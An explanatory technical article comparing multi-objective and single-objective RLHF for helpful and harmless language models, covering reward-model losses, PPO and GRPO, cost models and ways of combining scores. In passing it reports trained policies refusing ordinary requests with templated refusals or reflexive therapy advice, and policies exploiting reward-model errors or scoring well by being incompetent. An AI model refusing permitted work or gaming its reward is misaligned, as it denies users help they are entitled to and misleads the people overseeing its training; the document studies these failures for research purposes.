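# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless language models, compared with single-objective RLHF

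## How single-objective RLHF works, and where a second objective enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they would choose, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to turn a system that continues text into an assistant, which they generally want to be both helpful and harmless. Helpfulness means doing what the user asked and doing it well, and harmlessness means not producing harmful content. Researchers who measure harmlessness in a finished model usually call it safety.

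Single-objective RLHF trains a language model using one score per response, so that score has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness. Multi-objective methods score each property separately and keep the signals separate for longer. They still have to combine them at some point, because a model has one set of weights (the values inside the network that training adjusts) and each training step moves those weights in one direction.

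For most requests, it hardly matters where a second objective enters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes an ordinary request in which a user pastes in a few clumsy sentences about a trip to the shop and asks the model to check the grammar and spelling. The helpful reply corrects the mistakes, and nobody judging for harm would object to it.

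Suppose a user wants help finding a former colleague's private email address. Explaining where to look would be helpful, and the user's reasons are probably innocent. But the same reply would also help someone the colleague is trying to avoid, so a person judging only for harm might well prefer a refusal. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) describe a similar case, a request involving email. Their model trained on helpfulness judgements scored the informative reply higher, while the one trained on harmlessness judgements scored the refusal higher. They attribute the higher score for the refusal to the model treating the request as a breach of privacy.

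### From comparisons to a reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score well. RLHF is one of several training stages for today's assistants. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, but much of what makes a reply helpful or harmless cannot be checked this way and still depends on someone's preferences.

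Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, the response a person preferred, $y^+$, and the response they rejected, $y^-$. These choices are noisy. Bai and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed with the paid annotators only about 63% of the time.

The usual way to turn noisy choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, and the probability then depends only on the gap between two scores:

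$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The reward model $r_\phi$ is normally a language model with an extra output that produces one number. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

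If the preferred response scores one point higher than the other, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training therefore corrects the model most when it confidently scores the wrong response higher.

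Two features of this formula matter once there are two objectives. First, the loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own, and a high score means that a response is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. Second, the loss does not include the reason a response was preferred, so it treats a response preferred for being useful the same way as one preferred for being less offensive.

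### From a reward to a trained policy

The language model under training is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here an action is a whole response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\bar{r}(\theta) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta)$$

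The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. A response that is now ten times as likely as it was at the start therefore contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

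The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. If the policy could take any form, the best one would give each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model writes two responses equally often and their scores differ by one point. The ideal policy would prefer the higher-scoring response by odds of about 2.7 to 1 with $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. A small difference in score can therefore make the policy almost always choose one response over the other, including when the score combines two objectives.

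The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. Bai and colleagues tested for this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with both. The scores agreed up to roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Their own KL penalty was very light, though. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so it usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

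Nobody can compute the expected score exactly, because a model can write too many possible responses to list. Algorithms instead sample some responses, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. The size of each change depends on the response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimates the expected reward with a second trained network, the value model. It also limits how far one batch of samples can change the policy. The algorithm tracks the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action. Once the ratio has moved more than a set distance from 1, commonly 0.2, in the direction that improves the objective, moving it further brings no more improvement. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled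 so that random behaviour gave 0 and the best result gave 1, Schulman and colleagues obtained 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

For a language model, the value model is typically about as large as the policy itself and takes up a corresponding amount of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to get rid of it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation. The advantage of response $i$ is

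$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token (roughly, every word) of the response receives that same advantage. PPO's limit on the probability ratio stays in place. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and into the training objective directly, so that it does not disturb the advantages.

Suppose that four responses to one prompt score 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.5.

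| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

The update makes response 4 more likely and response 1 less likely, and barely changes the probabilities of the middle two. (The standard deviation here divides by four. Dividing by three, as some formulas do, would shrink every advantage by about 13%.) Doubling all four rewards, or adding ten to each, would leave the advantages in the last column unchanged, because GRPO uses only how responses compare within their group. If all four had scored the same, every advantage would be zero, and only the KL term would move the weights. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes this for problems that all or none of the sampled answers solve.

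Response 3 in the table may have scored 1.1 because it was useful and slightly risky, or because it was safe and rather dull. The single score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the steps after the reward model can't either.

### The 2022 experiment with mixed data

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave the standard early account of RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and collected separate human judgements for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or help and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red teaming, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons over three rounds. The third round, which used models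 already trained with RLHF, added only helpfulness data.

They then combined the two datasets, fitted a single reward model (which they call a preference model) to the mixture, and trained policies with PPO using its score as the reward. The proportions of the two datasets determine the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which no formula in the procedure specifies.

To see how much the proportions mattered, they trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of comparison did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score at chance, so what these models learned from one dataset was wrong for the other. The red-teaming data probably marks down many of the compliant replies that the helpfulness data favours.

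Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data helped, especially in large models. In a related test, the researchers kept all the data and multiplied the harmlessness part of the loss by a weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). They suggested that a large reward model may in effect sort requests into reasonable and harmful ones, then score each group by its own standard, which would be more elaborate than averaging the two objectives.

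Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. Refusing is easy to learn because the policy only has to recognise a dangerous request and decline it, whereas being useful takes skill. The team partly fixed the imbalance by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The balance could therefore shift in three places: the mix of comparisons, the weight in the loss and the mix of training prompts. Developers could not directly specify the balance they wanted in any of them.

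The researchers attributed part of the tension between the two aims to their data. Their red-teaming workers chose the worse reply at each turn, so the conversations deteriorated, and the reward model was trained on many examples of what to avoid but few of a thoughtful way to decline. The researchers recommended that others ask workers to choose the best reply instead.

An outside audit later found further problems with the comparisons, which Anthropic had released publicly as the HH-RLHF dataset. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the conversations marked as the more harmless of a pair. They judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question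 or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were marked as more harmless because the alternative was worse.

The auditors did the labelling themselves, and a stricter or looser reader would get different percentages. But the finding follows naturally from the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on which of two responses was judged less harmful, not on whether either was harmless. A policy trained on such data can raise its score by being incompetent. Chehbouni and colleagues also criticize the field for treating flaws in this dataset as an inevitable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. That seems right about part of the evidence, though better labels would not make the request for a colleague's address easier to answer. It also means that a better rule for combining the two scores cannot be expected to correct errors introduced by bad comparisons. The dataset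 is still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova counted over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and more than 500 public reward models trained on it.

### Two scores and the Pareto front

The multi-objective alternative starts by giving each response a pair of scores instead of one, a vector reward:

$$\mathbf{r}(x,y) = \big(r_{\text{help}}(x,y),\; r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)\big)$$

The two scores may come from separate reward models, and higher is better for both. A pair of scores carries more information than a single score, but two pairs cannot always be ranked, because each may be higher on a different score. When that happens, "maximise the reward" no longer identifies a best policy.

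What remains is a partial ordering. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available outcome dominates, so that from any point on it, improving one objective means worsening another. Suppose that three trained policies have these average scores, on a scale from 0 to 10:

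1. helpfulness 8, harmlessness 4
2. helpfulness 5, harmlessness 7
3. helpfulness 4, harmlessness 6

Policy 2 dominates policy 3 because it scores better on both objectives, so anyone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose policy 3. Policies 1 and 2 form the front. Neither dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding how much harmlessness three points of helpfulness are worth, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

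The front also depends on which policies are available. If someone trained a fourth policy that scored 8 and 7, it would dominate all three, and the apparent trade-off between policies 1 and 2 would have been a limit of the earlier training. Similarly, the larger reward models of Bai and colleagues were more accurate on both kinds of comparison at once. A method can therefore let a developer control which point on the front training reaches, or it can move the front outwards. Papers in this area do not always make clear which of the two their method does.

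Each single-objective RLHF training run produces a model with one trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers set this trade-off in advance through the mix of training data, usually without knowing where on the Pareto front the model will fall. To try another mix, they have to fit the reward model again.

### Where the two signals can merge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, sort recent methods into those that re-weight rewards, those that coordinate gradients and those that normalise the advantage of each reward separately. Adding the reward model at one end and constraints in the middle gives five stages at which two signals can become one:

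- The data and the reward model. Developers pool the comparisons and fit one model, as Anthropic did in 2022. Everything downstream sees a single score.
- The reward formula. Two reward models score each response, and a rule such as a weighted sum turns the two scores into one number before the algorithm computes any advantage.
- A constraint. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. The two scores still end up in one sum, but the weight on harm rises or falls during training according to whether the policy is over the limit.
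- The advantage. The algorithm compares the responses in a group once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and adds up the resulting advantages. In GRPO this differs from adding the rewards first, because each reward gets divided by its own standard deviation.
- The gradient. The algorithm works out separately how each objective would change the weights, and then combines the two directions, for example by removing the part of one that works against the other. No later stage is possible, because the next operation is the update itself.

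## Training one reward model or two

When annotators give one overall verdict on each pair of responses, they combine helpfulness and harmlessness before any model is trained on the data. Each annotator has to decide how much risk to accept for a more helpful response, and the recorded choice doesn't show what they decided.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared asking annotators for a single overall preference with asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the separate method, annotators first marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% on a single overall preference. The researchers also checked a tenth of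 the labels, and the share they approved was at least 90% with the separate method and below 80% with the single preference.

If every annotator gives the more common answer with the same probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The 69.00% agreement on helpfulness then corresponds to $p = 0.81$, and the 61.65% agreement on overall preference to $p = 0.74$. Under this simple model, about 19% of helpfulness labels go against the more common answer, compared with 26% of overall labels. Dai and colleagues compared agreement on one batch of responses, and the figures could well differ elsewhere, but it makes sense that annotators agree less on overall preference. For the request for a former colleague's email address, most people can say which reply is more useful and which is safer. To choose the better reply overall, they must also weigh usefulness against safety,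 and annotators do this differently.

### When the model cannot see the criterion

Asking separate questions helps much less if developers then pool the answers. In 2022, Anthropic's annotators judged one property at a time, but Anthropic trained a single reward model on their comparisons without indicating which property each one was about. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the model.

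They proved what Bradley–Terry training does in this situation. Given unlimited comparisons between random pairs, and a model free to give any response any score, training ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses, and the probability averages over the hidden criterion. The Borda count depends on how often a response wins and ignores by how much. Suppose that half the labels concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness, that annotators always pick the better response on the property they are judging, and that three responses have these true values:

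| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Cautious partial answer | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In every pair, the more helpful response is the less harmless one, so the labels split evenly. The reward model therefore gives all three responses the same score, even though the partial answer is nearly the best on both properties. Noisier labels would help, because people disagree more when two responses are close on a property. If the values in the table were Bradley–Terry scores, the partial answer would win about 63% of its comparisons with either of the others and get the highest score.

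Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and both together. They tested each one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into a harmful reply, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
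| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training one reward model on the pooled data lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by about four points, and it still scored the harmful reply higher for a quarter of the jailbreaks. The harmlessness-only model scored the harmless reply higher for nearly all of them, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance, so it was not usable alone.

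Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps one model but has it predict a spread of scores for each response. The spread tends to be wide where the two criteria disagree. Ranking responses by the bottom of their spread (the first percentile) cut the rate for one version of the model from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method is useful when nobody recorded which criterion an annotator applied. When developers have that record, as with HH-RLHF, they can fit two models and combine them explicitly.

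### A cost model with a fixed zero

A separate harmlessness model trained only on comparisons would still have no meaningful zero. Dai and colleagues used their safe and unsafe labels to fix this. They trained an ordinary reward model for helpfulness and a cost model $C_\psi$, in which a higher score means more harm.

Write $y^{a}$ for the more harmful response of a pair and $y^{b}$ for the less harmful one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The cost model's loss is

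$$\mathcal{L}_C(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(C_\psi(x,y^{a}) - C_\psi(x,y^{b})\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_a\, C_\psi(x,y^{a})\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_b\, C_\psi(x,y^{b})\big)\Big]$$

The pairwise term is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with "more harmful" in place of "preferred". The classification term pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues show that this term is also a Bradley–Terry comparison, against an imaginary response $y_0$ that lies on the line between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the safety label already determines whether a response is more or less harmful than it.

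If the model assigns costs of 3 and 1 to two unsafe responses, the pairwise loss is 0.13 and the classification loss is 0.36. Subtracting 4 from both costs makes them −1 and −3. The pairwise loss is still 0.13 because the gap hasn't changed, but the classification loss rises to 4.36 because the model now classifies both responses as safe.

In the first of three rounds of training, the cost model correctly ranked 74.47% of test pairs and correctly classified 95.62% of responses as safe or unsafe. Classification accuracy fell to about 85% in the later rounds. By then the team had added red-teaming prompts, which probably produced more borderline cases.

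The cost model needs both terms. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less efficiently. Training a classifier does little to separate the scores of bad and terrible responses, so the cost falls little when a policy moves from terrible responses to bad ones. Without the classification term, there is no zero at which to set a limit, and the method reduces to a fixed weighted sum of the two scores.

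The safety labels also deal with one of the faults that Chehbouni and colleagues found in HH-RLHF, where many of the responses marked as more harmless were themselves harmful. Dai and colleagues' scheme lets annotators mark both responses as unsafe. A response that is harmless because it is nonsense would still pass all 14 categories, and only the helpfulness model would penalise it.

### How accurate are separate models?

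Meta also trained two reward models, for the Llama 2 chat models it released in 2023, reasoning that one model might struggle to do well at both tasks. It tested each on both kinds of comparison:

| Reward model | Safety test set | Helpfulness test set |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 63.2% |

Each model did best on its own subject, though the safety model led on safety by less than two points. These averages include many pairs that annotators could barely tell apart. On pairs where annotators called one response significantly better, the safety model scored 94.3% on safety and the helpfulness model scored 89.9%. On helpfulness, the safety model scored 64.6% and the helpfulness model scored 80.7%.

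Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety comparisons and included 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training, which improved the safety model's accuracy when both responses were safe. The results compare two specialised models with each other, so they don't show how much worse a single model trained on the pooled data would have been.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested that directly in 2026. They trained six small language models, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2, as reward models, using the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, and the whole dataset separately. Repeating every run with three random seeds gave 54 reward models, which they evaluated on 17 helpfulness tasks and eight harmlessness tasks from three public benchmarks.

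To measure what the mixed models had kept, they defined behavioural retention. Let $U$ be the set of test items that the helpful model, the harmless model or both get right, and let $M$ be the set that the mixed model gets right. Then

$$\text{Retention} = \frac{|M \cap U|}{|U|}$$

Retention is the share of items solved by at least one specialist that the mixed model also solves. It averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.6225 on the harmlessness tasks, but varied widely. It was highest on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction following, and on requests that clearly should be refused. It was lowest on the adversarial parts of LLMBar, which pair a response that follows the instruction with one that looks good but doesn't follow it. The table gives average accuracies and retention for five of the tasks.

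| Task | Helpful model | Harmless model | Mixed model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% | 0.96 |
| LLMBar (adversarial neighbour) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 0.24 |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% | 0.43 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% | 0.86 |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% | 0.68 |

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training makes the two objectives interfere with each other, but the accuracies support a more qualified conclusion. XSTest contains unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and safe prompts that only sound alarming, such as those containing a word associated with violence. The harmless model got nearly all the unsafe prompts right and nearly all the safe ones wrong, as it would if it preferred refusals regardless of the request. The helpful model did the reverse. Averaged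 over the two groups, the harmless and helpful models each scored close to 50% and the mixed model scored 75%, so only the mixed model had learned something about which requests to refuse.

This doesn't show up in retention because the two specialists disagree so often. When they disagree on a two-way choice, one of them must be right, so almost every item counts as solved and retention is close to the mixed model's plain accuracy, as the table shows. A system that always consulted the right specialist would score about 95% on XSTest, but choosing the right specialist amounts to recognising which requests are dangerous.

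The low retention on LLMBar may not reflect a lost skill either. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to superficially helpful answers. However, the harmless model also picked the worse answer on most ordinary AlpacaEval items. A model that had learned to mark down helpful-looking replies would do badly on AlpacaEval and well on LLMBar, where the helpful-looking reply is the wrong one. A model could easily learn this from HH-RLHF, because many of the dataset's "more harmless" responses fail to answer the question.

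Pooling reduced accuracy most clearly on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, though the drop was smaller for larger SmolLM2 models. The mixed model was less accurate than the average of the two specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 points at 360 million and 1 point at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, but the SmolLM2 results fit what Bai and colleagues found in 2022 with models of up to 52 billion parameters.

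Even when mixed models ranked a pair correctly, they also gave scores closer to zero than the specialists did. In the PPO objective, halving every gap between scores has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$, so the policy would learn less from the same comparisons unless developers adjusted $\beta$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would cancel a uniform shrinkage.

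### Shared neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova also searched the models' neurons for the source of the conflict. A neuron is a single unit in a layer of the network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. For each model, they ablated the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's own kind of data, meaning they set those activations to zero.

Ablating these neurons in the harmless model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful model, ablation lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that the neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

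Ablation could produce much the same pattern by damaging the reward model generally. A damaged model would choose at random and score about 50% on a two-way test, and ablation moved accuracy towards 50% on nearly all of these tests, whether it started above or below that. The harmless model's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest prompts it should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on those it should answer. Removing randomly chosen neurons did less damage, so the selected ones matter, but this doesn't establish that they suppress the opposite objective.

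The evidence about overlap is more interesting. The neurons selected in the helpful model and those selected in the harmless model had about 50% in common, measured as the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. Random selection with the same number of neurons per layer gave 30%. The researchers then ablated three groups of neurons in the mixed model:

| Neurons ablated | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
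|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmless model only | −1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Helpful model only | 0.0 points | −0.8 points |

With 50% overlap, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

In the last experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared neurons do the same job in both specialists. They copied activations from each specialist in turn into the mixed model and checked whether accuracy on each task moved in the same direction (scored +1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random neurons, which is decent evidence that the two kinds of training use the same neurons for incompatible purposes. On helpfulness tasks, the average was −0.04 for shared neurons and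 +0.09 for random neurons, which is too close to zero to show much.

These results all come from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and from one dataset with known faults. Tanwar and Atanasova also trained no policies, so they didn't measure whether an assistant trained with a mixed reward model would behave worse.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) describes a model trained with GRPO that received a safety score on harmful prompts and a general preference score on harmless ones. This balanced safety and refusals better than using the preference score for every prompt. The training also used a dedicated moderation system to judge the harmful prompts, so the gain may come from a better judge as much as from separating the two scores.

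*Pragma-VL* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, compared reward models that have a single output with ones that have separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. Policies trained on the single output learned to give the same templated refusal to harmful and legitimate requests. OpenAI's training method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also scores helpfulness and safety separately.

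### Scoring more than two attributes

A single network can produce several scores, which gives developers an alternative to one pooled score or two separate networks. Researchers have extended this approach to attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. These models usually learn from ratings on a fixed scale. Ratings preserve information that comparisons discard. For example, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same comparison as a pair rated 2 and 3.

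*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained a model called ArmoRM to predict 19 such ratings. A second, small network uses the prompt to set the weight on each rating, so safety can count for a lot in a request about weapons and very little in a maths problem. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size and family. ArmoRM still combines the weighted ratings into one number, but developers can inspect which attributes produced it.

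The drawback is that careful ratings of several attributes cost more than a simple choice between two responses, and models trained only on ratings tend to be weak. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains one network to produce both an overall score, learned from comparisons, and a group of attribute scores, learned from ratings. The two datasets need not contain the same prompts. With 40,000 comparisons and a smaller set of human ratings, joint training raised the attribute scores of a 7-billion-parameter model from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench. In a 2-billion-parameter model, it raised the overall score from 64.2 to 71.0.

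A shared network helped both kinds of output here, whereas Tanwar and Atanasova found interference. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the objectives matter too. People usually prefer correct, coherent answers. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to their helpfulness and harmlessness data, large reward models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. Pooling the data seems to reduce performance little when the labels are compatible.

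Zhang and colleagues also used their joint model to train policies with PPO, measuring quality with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Measured quality kept rising with the joint model, whereas with an ordinary reward model it rose and then fell while the training score kept climbing. Their training attributes did not include harmlessness, so the result is only weak evidence about its conflict with helpfulness.

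### What separation leaves unsolved

A second reward model inherits any flaws in its labels. In HH-RLHF, every harmlessness comparison carries equal weight, whether the annotator asked about violent crime or about what they might spell in alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts than in the helpfulness ones. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data could learn to treat those words as signs of danger, perhaps more readily than one trained on both sets.

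Annotators don't always agree more when they are asked a narrower question. *Poolwise* (2026) reports how well one annotator's ratings matched the others' in HelpSteer2, the set of human ratings that Zhang and colleagues used. This reliability was 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.26 for coherence.

The scores from two reward models can also differ in scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair of responses should have a score gap of 2.2 if 90% of annotators agree on which is better, and 0.85 if 70% agree. If annotators are more consistent about helpfulness than about harm, the helpfulness scores will spread out more, and a plain sum of the two scores will favour helpfulness even if no one intended it to.

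The offset can also vary between prompts. *Poolwise* attributes 26% of the variation in human ratings on one dataset to differences between prompts and the rest to differences between responses to the same prompt. For one widely used 70-billion-parameter reward model, differences between prompts accounted for 57% of the variation in scores. This variation does little harm in GRPO, which subtracts each prompt's average score. It matters a great deal for a rule that compares a score with a fixed threshold, which is one reason to anchor the zero as the cost model does.

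Finally, separate scores can measure overlapping things. Wang and colleagues found that most of their 19 attribute scores rose with response length, so any positive weighting would have rewarded padding. From each of the other scores, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score, chosen to make the correlation with verbosity zero. Length is a nuisance that developers can reasonably subtract, but they can't use this correction to remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the more useful reply to a dangerous request often really is more harmful.

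## Combining two scores into one reward

PPO and GRPO both need a single number for each response, so developers who train separate helpfulness and safety models must combine the two scores, a step called scalarisation. Most published rules are versions of three formulas: a weighted sum, a product, and a piecewise reward, which uses one model's score under some conditions and the other's otherwise. The rest of training works as it does in single-objective RLHF.

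In the earlier example, a user wants a former colleague's private email address. The policy might refuse, give a partial answer that mentions where such addresses tend to appear, or give a full answer that explains the search step by step. Suppose the two models score each reply between 0 and 1, with higher scores better on both. The table shows the reward each formula would give.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight sum | Llama 2's rule, prompt tagged as risky | Llama 2's rule, prompt not tagged | Product |
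|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | **0.55** | **1.0** | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Partial answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The scores are the same throughout, but the refusal comes first in two columns and the partial answer in the other two.

### Weighted sums

Write $h$ for the helpfulness score and $s$ for the safety score. A weighted sum gives the reward

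$$R = w\,h + (1-w)\,s$$

where $w$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. The refusal earns $1 - 0.9w$, the full answer earns $0.1 + 0.8w$, and the partial answer earns 0.5 whatever the weight. To beat the refusal, the partial answer needs $w$ to be above 0.56. To beat the full answer, it needs $w$ to be below 0.50. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no weighted sum ever ranks the partial answer first.

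This happens because a policy that randomly refused half the time and answered in full the other half would average 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.55 for safety, which is slightly better than the partial answer. When the scores are summed, a moderately safe reply can get the same average score as an even mixture of very safe and very unsafe ones. For the same reason, developers can't reach some trade-offs by changing the weights.

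GRPO amplifies small differences in the sum. With equal weights, the refusal scores only 0.05 higher than the other two responses. But GRPO divides each response's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so the refusal gets an advantage of +1.4 and the other two get −0.7 each. If these were the only three samples, training would push the policy firmly towards refusing.

Developers often set the weights by hand. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to score responses for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and gave all four scores equal weight in GRPO. Equal weighting isn't neutral, because it makes safety a quarter of the reward. All four scores rose during training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, but they came from the same model that supplied the reward, so some improvement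 was almost guaranteed.

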